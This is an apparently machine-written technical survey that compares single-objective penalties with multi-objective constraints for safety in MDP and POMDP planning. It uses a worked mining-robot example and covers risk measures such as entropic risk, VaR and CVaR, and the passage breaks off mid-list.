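# Single-objective and multi-objective models for safety constraints in planning under uncertainty

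## Planning under uncertainty and the ways to state a safety requirement

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions in advance when chance affects their results and the planner may not know exactly what situation it faces. The planner uses a model that describes what can happen after each action and how likely each result is. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe a driverless car at a junction without traffic lights. The car should cross quickly, but slowing down first may be the better plan because this gives it time to gather evidence of what pedestrians and other drivers intend.

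Most planning methods look for the plan with the highest average reward, where reward is a number that measures how well things go at each step. A plan that does very well nine times in ten but wrecks the machine on the tenth may still have the highest average, and the machine's owner may reasonably refuse it. To rule out such a plan, the designer has to state a safety requirement mathematically, either as part of the quantity that the planner maximises or as a separate condition. Each approach has several versions, and a plan that satisfies one version can fail another.

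### Markov decision processes

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which applies when the agent (the robot, vehicle or program that acts) always sees the current state. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $R(s,a)$, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

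One execution produces a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1/2$, a reward of 100 counts for 100 now, 50 one step later and 25 the step after that. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and favours early rewards. If the designer enters harm as a negative reward, discounting has the side effect of giving little weight to harm far in the future.

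A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that chooses the next action. A deterministic policy always names one action, while a randomised policy may draw lots between several. Since chance decides the transitions, the return of a policy is a random quantity, and the usual yardstick is its mean, the expected value $V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}(G \mid \pi)$. For a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, the expected value satisfies the Bellman equation:

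$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. A planner can therefore solve a long problem by combining solutions to shorter ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) stresses that this depends on the return being a sum of rewards. It also restates a classical theorem that an infinite-horizon MDP with a single additive reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Under some safety requirements, the best policy may instead have to randomize between actions or take into account what has happened so far.

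### Hidden states and beliefs

Sensors are noisy, and some facts stay out of sight. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function $Z(o \mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent no longer sees the state. It keeps a belief $b$ instead, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises the belief after every step by Bayes' rule:

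$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\eta(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the action has led, and the factor $Z$ weights each candidate state by how well it fits the observation. The denominator $\eta(o \mid b,a)$ is the overall probability of that observation, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the purpose of maximising expected return, the belief is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic: as Lauri and colleagues explain, it replaces the whole history of actions and observations, and it does not grow with time. The planner can thus treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The best achievable expected value from a belief is

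$$V^{*}(b) = \max_{a} \Big( R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \eta(o \mid b,a)\, V^{*}(b') \Big)$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ under the belief.

In *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, Jamgochian (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about outcomes, which an MDP captures, from uncertainty about the state, which requires a POMDP. He notes that hidden states make safety harder because the agent may lack the information it needs to satisfy the requirement. It may have to spend time gathering that information.

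### The mining robot

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, illustrate the problem with a POMDP small enough to work by hand. A robot has to mine a deposit of ore. The ore is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1, and the robot cannot see which. It has four actions:

- Safe mining works on either type with probability 0.6. When it does not work it changes nothing, and the robot can try again.
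- Mining for type 1 always succeeds on type 1 ore and causes a catastrophic, permanent failure on type 2.
- Mining for type 2 does the reverse.
- Sensing reveals the type and takes one step, after which the robot can use the matching mode without risk.

The robot receives a reward of 100 for mining ore, once, on the step after the successful action. The discount factor is 1/2, so success on the first action gives a return of 50, success on the second gives 25, and each further step of delay halves the return. All other rewards are 0, so catastrophic failure carries no negative reward, and the robot receives 0 from then on.

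Suppose the robot tries safe mining and it fails. The numerator of the belief update is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for type 1 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for type 2. The denominator is their sum, 0.4, so the belief remains 0.9 and 0.1. It does not change because safe mining is equally likely to fail on both types. Sensing, however, makes the robot certain of the type.

The equation for $V^{*}$ then gives the best first action. Mining for type 1 has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 = 45, compared with 5 for mining for type 2 and 25 for sensing. A safe attempt, followed by the best continuation, has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × ½ × 45 = 39. A planner that maximises expected value will therefore mine for type 1 immediately and accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Chatterjee and colleagues reach the same answer by checking every sensible policy.

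### One quantity or two

Someone who objects to that gamble can change the problem in several ways. In a single-objective model, safety enters through the same quantity that measures performance, or else the whole task becomes one yes-or-no goal. The main versions are these:

- A penalty subtracts an amount from the reward whenever a bad event occurs, and the planner maximises the expected return as before.
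- A risk-sensitive return scores the distribution of the return instead of its plain mean, for instance by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes.
- A guaranteed minimum return is a floor that every possible execution must meet, and the planner picks the policy with the highest mean among those that meet it.
- Safe reachability, which Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, developed for POMDPs, requires the agent to reach a goal with at least a stated probability while keeping the probability of unsafe states below another threshold.

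A multi-objective model keeps a separate safety quantity, often a cost $C(s,a)$ that builds up alongside the reward. It comes in these forms:

- A chance constraint limits the probability that a stated bad event ever occurs, and the planner maximises expected return within that limit.
- An expected-cost constraint limits the average accumulated cost in the same way.
- A full trade-off analysis sets no limit in advance and returns the policies that no other policy matches or beats on every objective.

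In symbols, with $\delta$ for the permitted probability and $\hat{c}$ for the cost budget, the two kinds of limit are

$$\mathbb{P}(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t) \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} C(s_t,a_t)\Big) \le \hat{c}$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit constraints on expected cost and on the probability of failure into one template, but point out that they are not equivalent. For the mining robot, the two are equivalent if the designer assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 to catastrophic failure, because the robot can fail only once and its expected cost therefore equals its probability of failure. The two quantities differ where harm can recur or varies in size.

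The case for a single reward rests on a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal can express any goal or purpose. Roijers and colleagues accept that designers can often combine several objectives into one number, but object that someone must first decide how much of one objective to trade for another, which may be hard or unnatural. When the reward is a vector with one entry per objective, policies no longer have a single ranking from worst to best, because one may have more reward and another less risk. A constraint settles such comparisons by priority, ranking every policy that breaks it below every policy that meets it, regardless of reward.

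Single-objective and multi-objective models differ in how the designer states the safety requirement, but they can use similar algorithms. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when reward and cost use the same discount, the value of "reward plus a multiple of cost" equals the value of the reward plus that multiple of the value of the cost. Many solvers for expected-cost constraints use this property to work internally with a penalty. In a penalty model, the designer sets the penalty and accepts the resulting risk, whereas in a constrained model the designer sets the acceptable risk and the solver searches for a penalty that achieves it. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, give this as a practical reason to keep reward and cost separate, since their planner can aim at a target level of safety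 without anyone first tuning the balance between the two. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adopt the same separation for world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions, and list a safety cost alongside the reward among the things such a model may predict.

A few formulations are hard to classify in this scheme. A guaranteed minimum return is a constraint, and a planner may have to give up a good deal of average reward to meet it. It still belongs with the single-objective models, because it constrains the return itself and not a second quantity. The same is true of the looser variant in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), where the return has to reach a given level only with a given probability. This variant resembles a chance constraint, but the bad event is a low return,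 which need not involve any dangerous state.

Safe reachability is the hardest requirement to classify. It counts as single-objective because it has no reward to maximise, only a test that a policy passes or fails. Yet the designer specifies unsafe states separately from the goal, much as in a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by García and Fernández that instead sorted criteria into constrained, worst-case, risk-sensitive and other. Worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria both use only the return, so they count as single-objective here.

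### Six policies for the robot

The table sets out six policies for the mining robot, in order of their mean return. "Failure" means the catastrophic kind.

| Policy | Returns and their probabilities | Mean | Worst case | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mine for type 1 at once | 50 (90%), 0 (10%) | 45 | 0 | 10% |
| B: safe mining once, then mine for type 1 | 50 (60%), 25 (36%), 0 (4%) | 39 | 0 | 4% |
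| C: safe mining until it succeeds | 50 (60%), 25 (24%), 12.5 (9.6%), 6.25 (3.84%) and so on | 37.5 | 0 | 0% |
| D: safe mining twice, then sense | 50 (60%), 25 (24%), 6.25 (16%) | 37 | 6.25 | 0% |
| E: safe mining once, then sense | 50 (60%), 12.5 (40%) | 35 | 12.5 | 0% |
| F: sense first | 25 (100%) | 25 | 25 | 0% |

Chatterjee and colleagues state the six means or give a formula for them, and they give the worst cases of A, B, D and F. The 12.5 for E is the payoff in another of their examples. The return distributions, the probabilities of failure and the worst case of C follow by arithmetic from their example.

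Policies B, D and E each stop after a fixed number of safe attempts, even though the belief is still 0.9 and 0.1. They have to count attempts, so they depend on the history and not on the belief alone.

Chatterjee and colleagues define a policy's worst case as the lowest return (strictly, the greatest lower bound) over all executions that the policy permits. Under C, safe mining could miss forever, and that endless run returns 0. The run has probability 0, so C mines the ore with probability 1 but does not guarantee a positive return. A requirement that must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, is weaker than one that must hold on every possible execution, and C meets the requirement to mine the ore only in the weaker sense.

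How the policies rank on safety, and where C ranks in particular, depends on what "safe" means. If it means that the robot does not destroy its own operation, the last column shows that C, D, E and F are perfectly safe, followed by B and then A. If it means a good worst case, F is the safest, followed by E and D, while A, B and C are tied for last.

Another reading of safety considers how often the return falls below a threshold, which somebody has to choose. To motivate their work, Chatterjee and colleagues suppose that payoffs below 10 are undesirable. With that threshold, the robot's probability of an undesirable return, again by arithmetic, is 0% for E and F, 4% for B, 6.4% for C, 10% for A and 16% for D. Policy D now ranks last, behind the outright gamble, although it never fails catastrophically and has a guaranteed minimum return. Lowering the threshold to 5 moves D from last to a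 tie for first with E and F at 0%, while C drops to about 2.6% and B and A are unchanged.

The disagreement affects which policies are worth considering. A designer who cares about the mean and the probability of failure would discard D, E and F, because C has a higher mean than any of them and the same zero probability of failure. A designer who cares about the mean and the worst case would discard B and C, because A has a higher mean and the same worst case of 0. Only A survives both comparisons, although a cautious person would probably reject it first.

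This happens because the return measures delay and failure on a single scale of payoff, where ore that arrives late earns little and a wrecked operation earns nothing. A floor on the return therefore guards against both, while a limit on the probability of failure ignores delay. The right choice depends on the job. For a rescue robot, a long delay may itself be the harm, in which case D, E and F are sensible policies. For a mining company with one expensive machine, choosing them means accepting a trade-off mostly to protect against delay.

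## One reward with a penalty for harm

The mining robot's reward gives 0 for a wrecked operation and also 0 for ore that the robot never gets around to mining. The simplest way to make the robot more careful is to charge it for the wreck. The designer picks a cost $C(s,a)$ that marks the harmful event and a penalty $P$ that prices it, and gives the planner one combined reward:

$$R_P(s,a) = R(s,a) - P\,C(s,a)$$

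Nothing else in the model changes.

### The case for a single reward

Adding a penalty for harm to a single reward has practical advantages because it changes the planning problem very little. Whiteson and Roijers (2016), in *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, explain that combining several rewards with fixed weights produces an ordinary MDP, so any standard solver can handle it and a deterministic optimal policy always exists. In their classification of multi-objective problems, this is the only case that needs no special methods.

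A deterministic policy is also easier to defend. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) points out that randomised decisions raise questions about accountability and explanation in applications such as autonomous driving, and that engineers may find them hard to sell.

Replanning also works with a penalised reward because the problem obeys the Bellman equation. The plan that looks best now still looks best when the robot reaches its next belief and plans again. Constrained POMDPs can lack this property, and *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that this often makes replanning in them ineffective.

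Finally, some harms have a price. If the worst that can happen is the loss of a machine, and a new machine costs as much as four deposits of ore are worth, then a penalty of 400 is an accurate measure of the harm. An owner with many robots and many deposits will earn the most by maximising the penalised return, and has no reason to limit failures separately.

### The axioms behind it

Sutton's reward hypothesis, if it is true, gives the penalty a theoretical defence. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must look like for the hypothesis to hold. They consider finite histories of observations and actions, and a person who compares probability distributions over such histories. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the person likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \sim Y$ if the person is indifferent. The five axioms are:

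- Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: $X \succeq Y$ if and only if $pX + (1-p)Z \succeq pY + (1-p)Z$, for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing both options with the same third option does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if $X \succeq Y \succeq Z$, then some probability $p$ makes $pX + (1-p)Z \sim Y$. There is always a break-even point.
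- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: for every single step $t$ (an observation and an action) there is a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $X$ and $Y$,

$$\tfrac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot X) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}\,Y \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot Y) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}\,X$$

Here $t \cdot X$ means step $t$ followed by $X$. The axiom requires the difference between two futures to matter $\gamma(t)$ times as much after step $t$ as it would without that step.

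The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value reproduces the person's preferences, but $u$ may depend on the whole history in a way that no step-by-step reward can match. The fifth axiom closes that gap. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

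$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$. The discount may differ from step to step, which is more freedom than a standard MDP allows.

For safety, the argument depends mostly on the independence axiom, which is hard to reject outright. Suppose a designer prefers policy C (safe mining until it succeeds) to policy A (mining for type 1 at once). Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the robot works on this deposit or does something else. It would be odd for the coin toss to make the designer prefer A. Someone who accepts independence and the other four axioms must also accept that some single reward captures the goal, including any penalty for a wreck.

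### The jump at 150

The robot's reward for ore arrives on the step after the successful action, so suppose that the penalty $P$ likewise falls once, on the step after a catastrophic failure. Policy A fails with probability 0.1, and the discount factor of 1/2 halves the charge. Its penalised value is therefore

$$45 - 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times P = 45 - 0.05P$$

Policy B (one safe attempt, then mining for type 1) fails with probability 0.04. It can only fail on its second action, so discounting reduces the penalty to $P/4$ and the policy's value is $39 - 0.01P$. Policy C never fails, so its value stays at 37.5.

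| Penalty $P$ | A (10% failure) | B (4% failure) | C (0% failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 39 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 38 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 35 | 37 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 25 | 35 | 37.5 |

The planner picks A when the penalty is below 150 and C when it is above 150. B is never strictly better than both, because a failed safe attempt leaves the belief at 0.9 and 0.1. The robot then faces the same decision again, so if gambling is worthwhile on the second action, it was already worthwhile on the first. The planner never picks sensing, which is worth only 25.

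Suppose a designer would tolerate a 5% chance of failure. The best policy within that limit tosses a fair coin at the start, then follows A on heads and C on tails. It fails 5% of the time and earns 41.25 on average, compared with 39 for B, the best deterministic policy that meets the limit. No penalty makes this coin toss the unique optimum, because A scores higher when $P$ is below 150 and C scores higher when $P$ is above 150. At exactly 150, the coin toss ties with A, B, C and every mixture of them, so a solver that breaks ties arbitrarily could return a policy with any failure probability from 0 to 10%.

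We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its expected discounted failure on the horizontal axis (0.05 for A, 0.01 for B, 0 for C) and its mean reward on the vertical axis. Policies with equal penalised value lie on a straight line of slope $P$, and maximising that value amounts to sliding the line upwards as far as it can go while still touching the set of achievable points. This set is convex because the robot can choose randomly between any two policies, which makes every point on the segment between them achievable. A line sliding off a convex polygon last touches it at a corner, or along a whole edge if their slopes match. Here A and C are corners, the edge between them has slope $(45 - 37.5)/0.05 = 150$, B lies on that edge, and the coin toss is at its midpoint. A weighted sum can make a corner the unique optimum, but it cannot do so for a point partway along an edge,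 such as B or the coin toss.

B does even worse if the designer penalizes the undiscounted probability of failure. The jump then comes at 75, and B falls strictly below the edge, since a lottery that follows A with probability 0.4 has the same 4% risk as B and earns 40.5 instead of 39. Whiteson and Roijers give a starker case, in which three policies for mining gold and silver have values (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The third is not optimal under any linear weights, though a person who wants some of each metal and cannot randomize between policies might well choose it.

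Whether the jump is a defect depends on what the designer wants. An owner who values the loss from a wreck at 100 should gamble, one who values it at 200 should not, and 5% has no special significance for either. The jump is a problem for a designer who needs a particular level of risk, perhaps one set by a regulator, and uses the penalty to reach it.

That designer also has to recompute the penalty whenever the model changes. If the ore is type 1 with probability $q$ instead of 0.9, the jump occurs at a penalty of $(100q - 75)/(1-q)$, which is 25 for $q = 0.8$ and 400 for $q = 0.95$. A fixed penalty of 200 therefore produces no failures when $q = 0.9$ but a 5% failure rate when $q = 0.95$. An owner with a price in mind would find this sensible, because the gamble has become better.

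### The same jump in other problems

Undurti and How (2010), in *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs*, reported that large penalties are a poor substitute for constraints even in a simple planning problem. They built a planner that enforces the constraint explicitly. Wang and colleagues cite this counterexample in their work on safe reachability, and describe the policies that penalties produce as either too conservative or too risky, depending on the reward function. The mining robot behaves the same way.

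Szepesvári's counterexample is fully observable and has two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay or move right, and an agent on the right stays there. Moving right earns +1 in the main reward and −1 in a second reward, staying on the left earns 0 in both, and staying on the right earns +1 in both. The agent must maximise the main reward while keeping the expected second reward at or above 0. For simplicity, only the first step counts.

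If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best permitted policy stays there with probability 0.75 and moves right otherwise. It earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as the best permitted deterministic policy. Adding $\lambda$ times the second reward to the main one makes moving right worth $1 - \lambda$ and staying worth 0, so the agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, all probabilities of moving are equally good.

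One could attribute the trouble in these two examples to the need to randomize. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a more ordinary task in which the problem could equally be a lack of memory. An agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and otherwise wants to be at a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. With fixed weights on the two regions, the agent either returns to base as often as it can or settles in the region with the larger weight and never leaves. If both weights equal the reward for being at base, every policy is optimal.

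Calvo-Fullana and colleagues obtain the correct behaviour with a simple policy that chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. A fixed patrol that spends two steps in the first region, one at base, two in the second region and one at base would also work, but the agent would have to remember where it is in the cycle.

### What a scalar reward cannot express

Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict between constraints and a single reward to two of their axioms, independence and continuity. Their example is a small environment with four possible histories, but the robot with a 5% limit on failure shows the same conflict.

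The designer ranks C above A because A breaks the limit. A half-and-half mixture of A and C fails 5% of the time, which the limit permits, and earns 41.25. Mixing C with itself in the same way gives C, which earns 37.5. The designer now prefers the mixture that contains A, and this reversal violates independence.

Continuity fails because the designer's ranking changes abruptly at the 5% limit. The designer ranks the coin toss above C and C above A, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and A to be exactly as good as C. But any mixture that includes A, however small its share, fails more than 5% of the time and therefore ranks below C.

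These violations can be read as an argument against constraints, since the designer who approves the coin toss would no longer approve of following A once the coin has come up heads. But a limit on how often a design may fail applies to the design as a whole, and a designer can set one without claiming that each branch would pass on its own. A utility theory without the continuity axiom has also existed since 1953, when, as Bowling and colleagues note, Hausner dropped the axiom and arrived at utilities with several dimensions.

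Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove more general limits for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They define a task as a complete ranking of all policies, reasoning that planners in complex environments rarely find the optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies they do find. This definition matters because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, so there would be little to prove if a task were just one desired policy.

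Their first theorem concerns rules for combining several rewards. If a single reward reproduces a rule's ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce rules that are not weighted sums, except in degenerate cases. Such rules include strict priority between objectives, maximising the worst-performing objective, and maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another.

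The robot example shows why the complete ranking matters. Suppose that the designer forbids any chance of failure. A penalty of 200 correctly makes C optimal. But policy F (sense first) earns 25 and never fails, so the designer also wants it to rank above every policy that can fail. At a penalty of 200, B still scores 37. Raising the penalty above 1,400 pushes B below F, but then a policy that makes several safe attempts before risking failure outranks F, because its small and distant risk barely lowers its score. For any finite penalty, enough safe attempts bring the score of such a policy close to 37.5. This incorrect ranking never affects a planner that finds the exact optimum, but it might affect an approximate one.

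The second theorem is about attitudes to risk, which economists often model by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each further gain counts for less. Skalse and Abate ask whether a new reward could produce a return equal to such a function of the old return. For discount factors of at least 0.5, they show that if two rewards rank all conceivable executions in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This excludes the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions, among others.

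For example, the robot's ore is worth $100/2^k$ if it arrives after $k$ steps. If the designer changes the payment for ore to $r$ and adds a payment $c$ for each step of waiting, the total becomes $2c + (r - 2c)/2^k$, which is a constant plus a multiple of the original. To flatten the curve, so that late ore loses less of its value relative to early ore, the designer would need a payment that depends on $k$. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each final state. In these environments, a reward on the final states can encode any function of the return, because each final state determines the history.

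Skalse and Abate's third theorem covers what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. For any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no ordinary reward works in every environment unless the task does not actually depend on what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation for agents that learn in unknown surroundings. It matters less for planning, because a planner has a model and can compute which states allow a return, although someone must redo the calculation whenever the model changes.

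Other work also finds limits on what a single reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward exists for a task and construct one if it does. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wide class of problems that includes constrained MDPs cannot be formulated with a reward that stays fixed over time.

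### What the right multiplier recovers

Defenders of the single reward have two replies. The first is that the right penalty, known in optimisation as a Lagrange multiplier, does solve the constrained problem in a sense. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues restate a theorem that the best value under the constraints equals the value of the penalised problem at the best multiplier, after adding back the penalty for the harm the constraints permit. In the robot example, the penalised value at 150 is 37.5, and the permitted discounted failure of 0.025 adds back 150 × 0.025 = 3.75, for a total of 41.25, which is what the coin toss earns. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is among the optimal policies of the penalised one.

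The multiplier therefore gives the achievable value and a set of policies that includes the solution to the constrained problem. It identifies that solution only if the set contains one policy. Ties are probably common, because the penalised problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, the constrained problem often needs a randomised one, and both must be in the set.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy earns the same on average, but only the equally random one cannot be exploited. Similarly, the right policy among the tied ones is the one that would score no worse if the multiplier were chosen again. Solvers for expected-cost constraints must therefore also find or mix the tied policies.

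Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the search by updating the multiplier while the agent acts. They add it to the state and train a policy to respond optimally to every value of the multiplier. During execution, the multiplier rises while the agent is behind on a requirement and falls while it is ahead. In the monitoring task, this makes the agent switch between regions, with the multiplier tracking how much more time the agent must spend in each one.

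They prove that such an agent meets every constraint on its long-run average with probability 1, and that its average reward is within a small margin of the optimum. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates of progress, and some policy that does better than every constraint requires. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

The guarantee applies to the agent's behaviour over time, not to any one policy, so one cannot stop the process and keep the current policy as the solution. It also holds only on average over a long run. A company that mines thousands of deposits and replaces wrecked robots could use the method to hold its failure rate at 5%, but the guarantee would not cover a single robot mining a single deposit.

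### What memory recovers

The other reply is to add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that the reward can depend on it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this and applies a penalty when the accumulated cost breaks the constraint, with versions for limits on expected cost, on the probability of a violation and on CVaR. In its benchmark tests, the method beat leading alternatives on reward, on keeping to the constraint, or on both. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter design by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out, so that the agent aims to stay within it with probability 1. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one and can therefore prove limits on both the lost reward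 and the constraint violation.

Letting the reward depend on earlier outcomes fixes violations of the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to add 0 or 1, while the designer wants to maximise the mean total minus a multiple of its variance. If the multiple is greater than 2, the best policy is to choose whichever number did not come up first, so that the total is always 1. Only a reward that takes the first number into account can produce this behaviour.

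Violations of independence and continuity are different, because both belong to the first four axioms, which guarantee that a utility function over histories exists. A requirement on how often something happens across many executions depends on information that a record of the current execution does not contain. The robot's spent cost is 0 at every moment before a failure, so adding it to the state changes nothing and the jump stays at 150. Adding a step counter helps a little, because the designer could then penalize failure heavily on the first action, lightly on the second and heavily again afterwards, which would make B, with its 4% risk, the unique optimum. No amount of memory lets a reward single out a 5% risk, because any reward on histories has a deterministic optimum and no deterministic policy for this robot fails exactly 5% of the time.

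## Risk-sensitive return

With a risk-sensitive return, safety depends on how the planner summarizes the returns that a policy might produce. The planner keeps the robot's reward unchanged but replaces the average return with a score that gives bad outcomes more weight. This differs from adding a penalty, which changes the reward and keeps the average.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, motivate the idea with a robot crossing rubble to rescue a victim. The planned route could trap the robot, while a detour would delay the rescue. A planner that plans only for the worst case may find no acceptable path, and one that plans only for the average may take risks that end the mission. A risk-sensitive score lies between the two. The designer also doesn't have to list the unsafe states, because getting stuck and arriving late both lower the return.

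### Exponential utility and entropic risk

The classical version applies a concave utility function to the return, the exponential $u(g) = -e^{-\beta g}$ with a positive coefficient $\beta$. Converting the expected utility back into units of reward gives the entropic risk of the return:

$$\rho_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big(e^{-\beta G}\big)$$

The risk-sensitive return is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that has the same expected utility as the gamble. Howard and Matheson introduced this criterion to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972).

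The coefficient $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that entropic risk approaches the mean as $\beta$ goes to 0, and an extreme value of the return as $\beta$ becomes large. With the sign used here, that extreme is the worst outcome. For small $\beta$, entropic risk is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) also states. This approximation can be poor at the coefficients that matter. For policy A (mining for type 1 at once) and $\beta = 0.08$, it gives 36, but the true value is 26.9.

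### Variance, quantiles and tails

A planner could also maximise the mean return minus a multiple of its variance, $\mathbb{E}(G) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. Akella and colleagues trace this approach to Markowitz's model of investment portfolios. However, it penalises returns above the mean as well as those below it. Policy C (safe mining until it succeeds) never wrecks the robot, yet its return has a variance of 260, compared with 225 for the outright gamble.

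Value at risk (VaR) considers only the lower end of the distribution. In the form that Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use for rewards, VaR at level $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup\{z : \mathbb{P}(G < z) \le \alpha\}$$

The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most $\alpha$. Policy A's return is below 50 exactly 10% of the time, so its VaR at the 10% level is 50. It would still be 50 if a wreck reduced the return by a million, because VaR doesn't depend on how far below the threshold the return falls.

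CVaR fills that gap by averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{z}\Big(z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\max(z - G,\,0)\big)\Big)$$

The expectation on the right is the average shortfall below a target $z$, and VaR is a target that attains the supremum. Half of A's worst 20% of outcomes are wrecks worth 0 and the other half are successes worth 50, so its CVaR at 20% is 25.

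A second interpretation of CVaR is probably the best argument for using it in safety work. Hau and colleagues restate a theorem that CVaR equals the lowest mean an adversary could produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities, multiplying each by at most $1/\alpha$. At the 20% level, the adversary can raise A's chance of a wreck from 10% to 50%, which again gives a mean of 25. CVaR at this level therefore protects against a model that understates the probability of disaster by up to a factor of five, which is useful because the probabilities of rare disasters are often the least reliable numbers in a model.

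Entropic value at risk (EVaR) restricts the adversary in a different way, by limiting the relative entropy between the altered and original distributions to $-\log \alpha$. It also has a formula in terms of entropic risk:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\Big(\rho_\beta(G) + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta}\Big)$$

### The axioms of coherent risk

Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk in 1999. Akella and colleagues state them for costs. For a score $\rho$ of returns, where higher is better, they become:

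- Monotonicity: if one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high.
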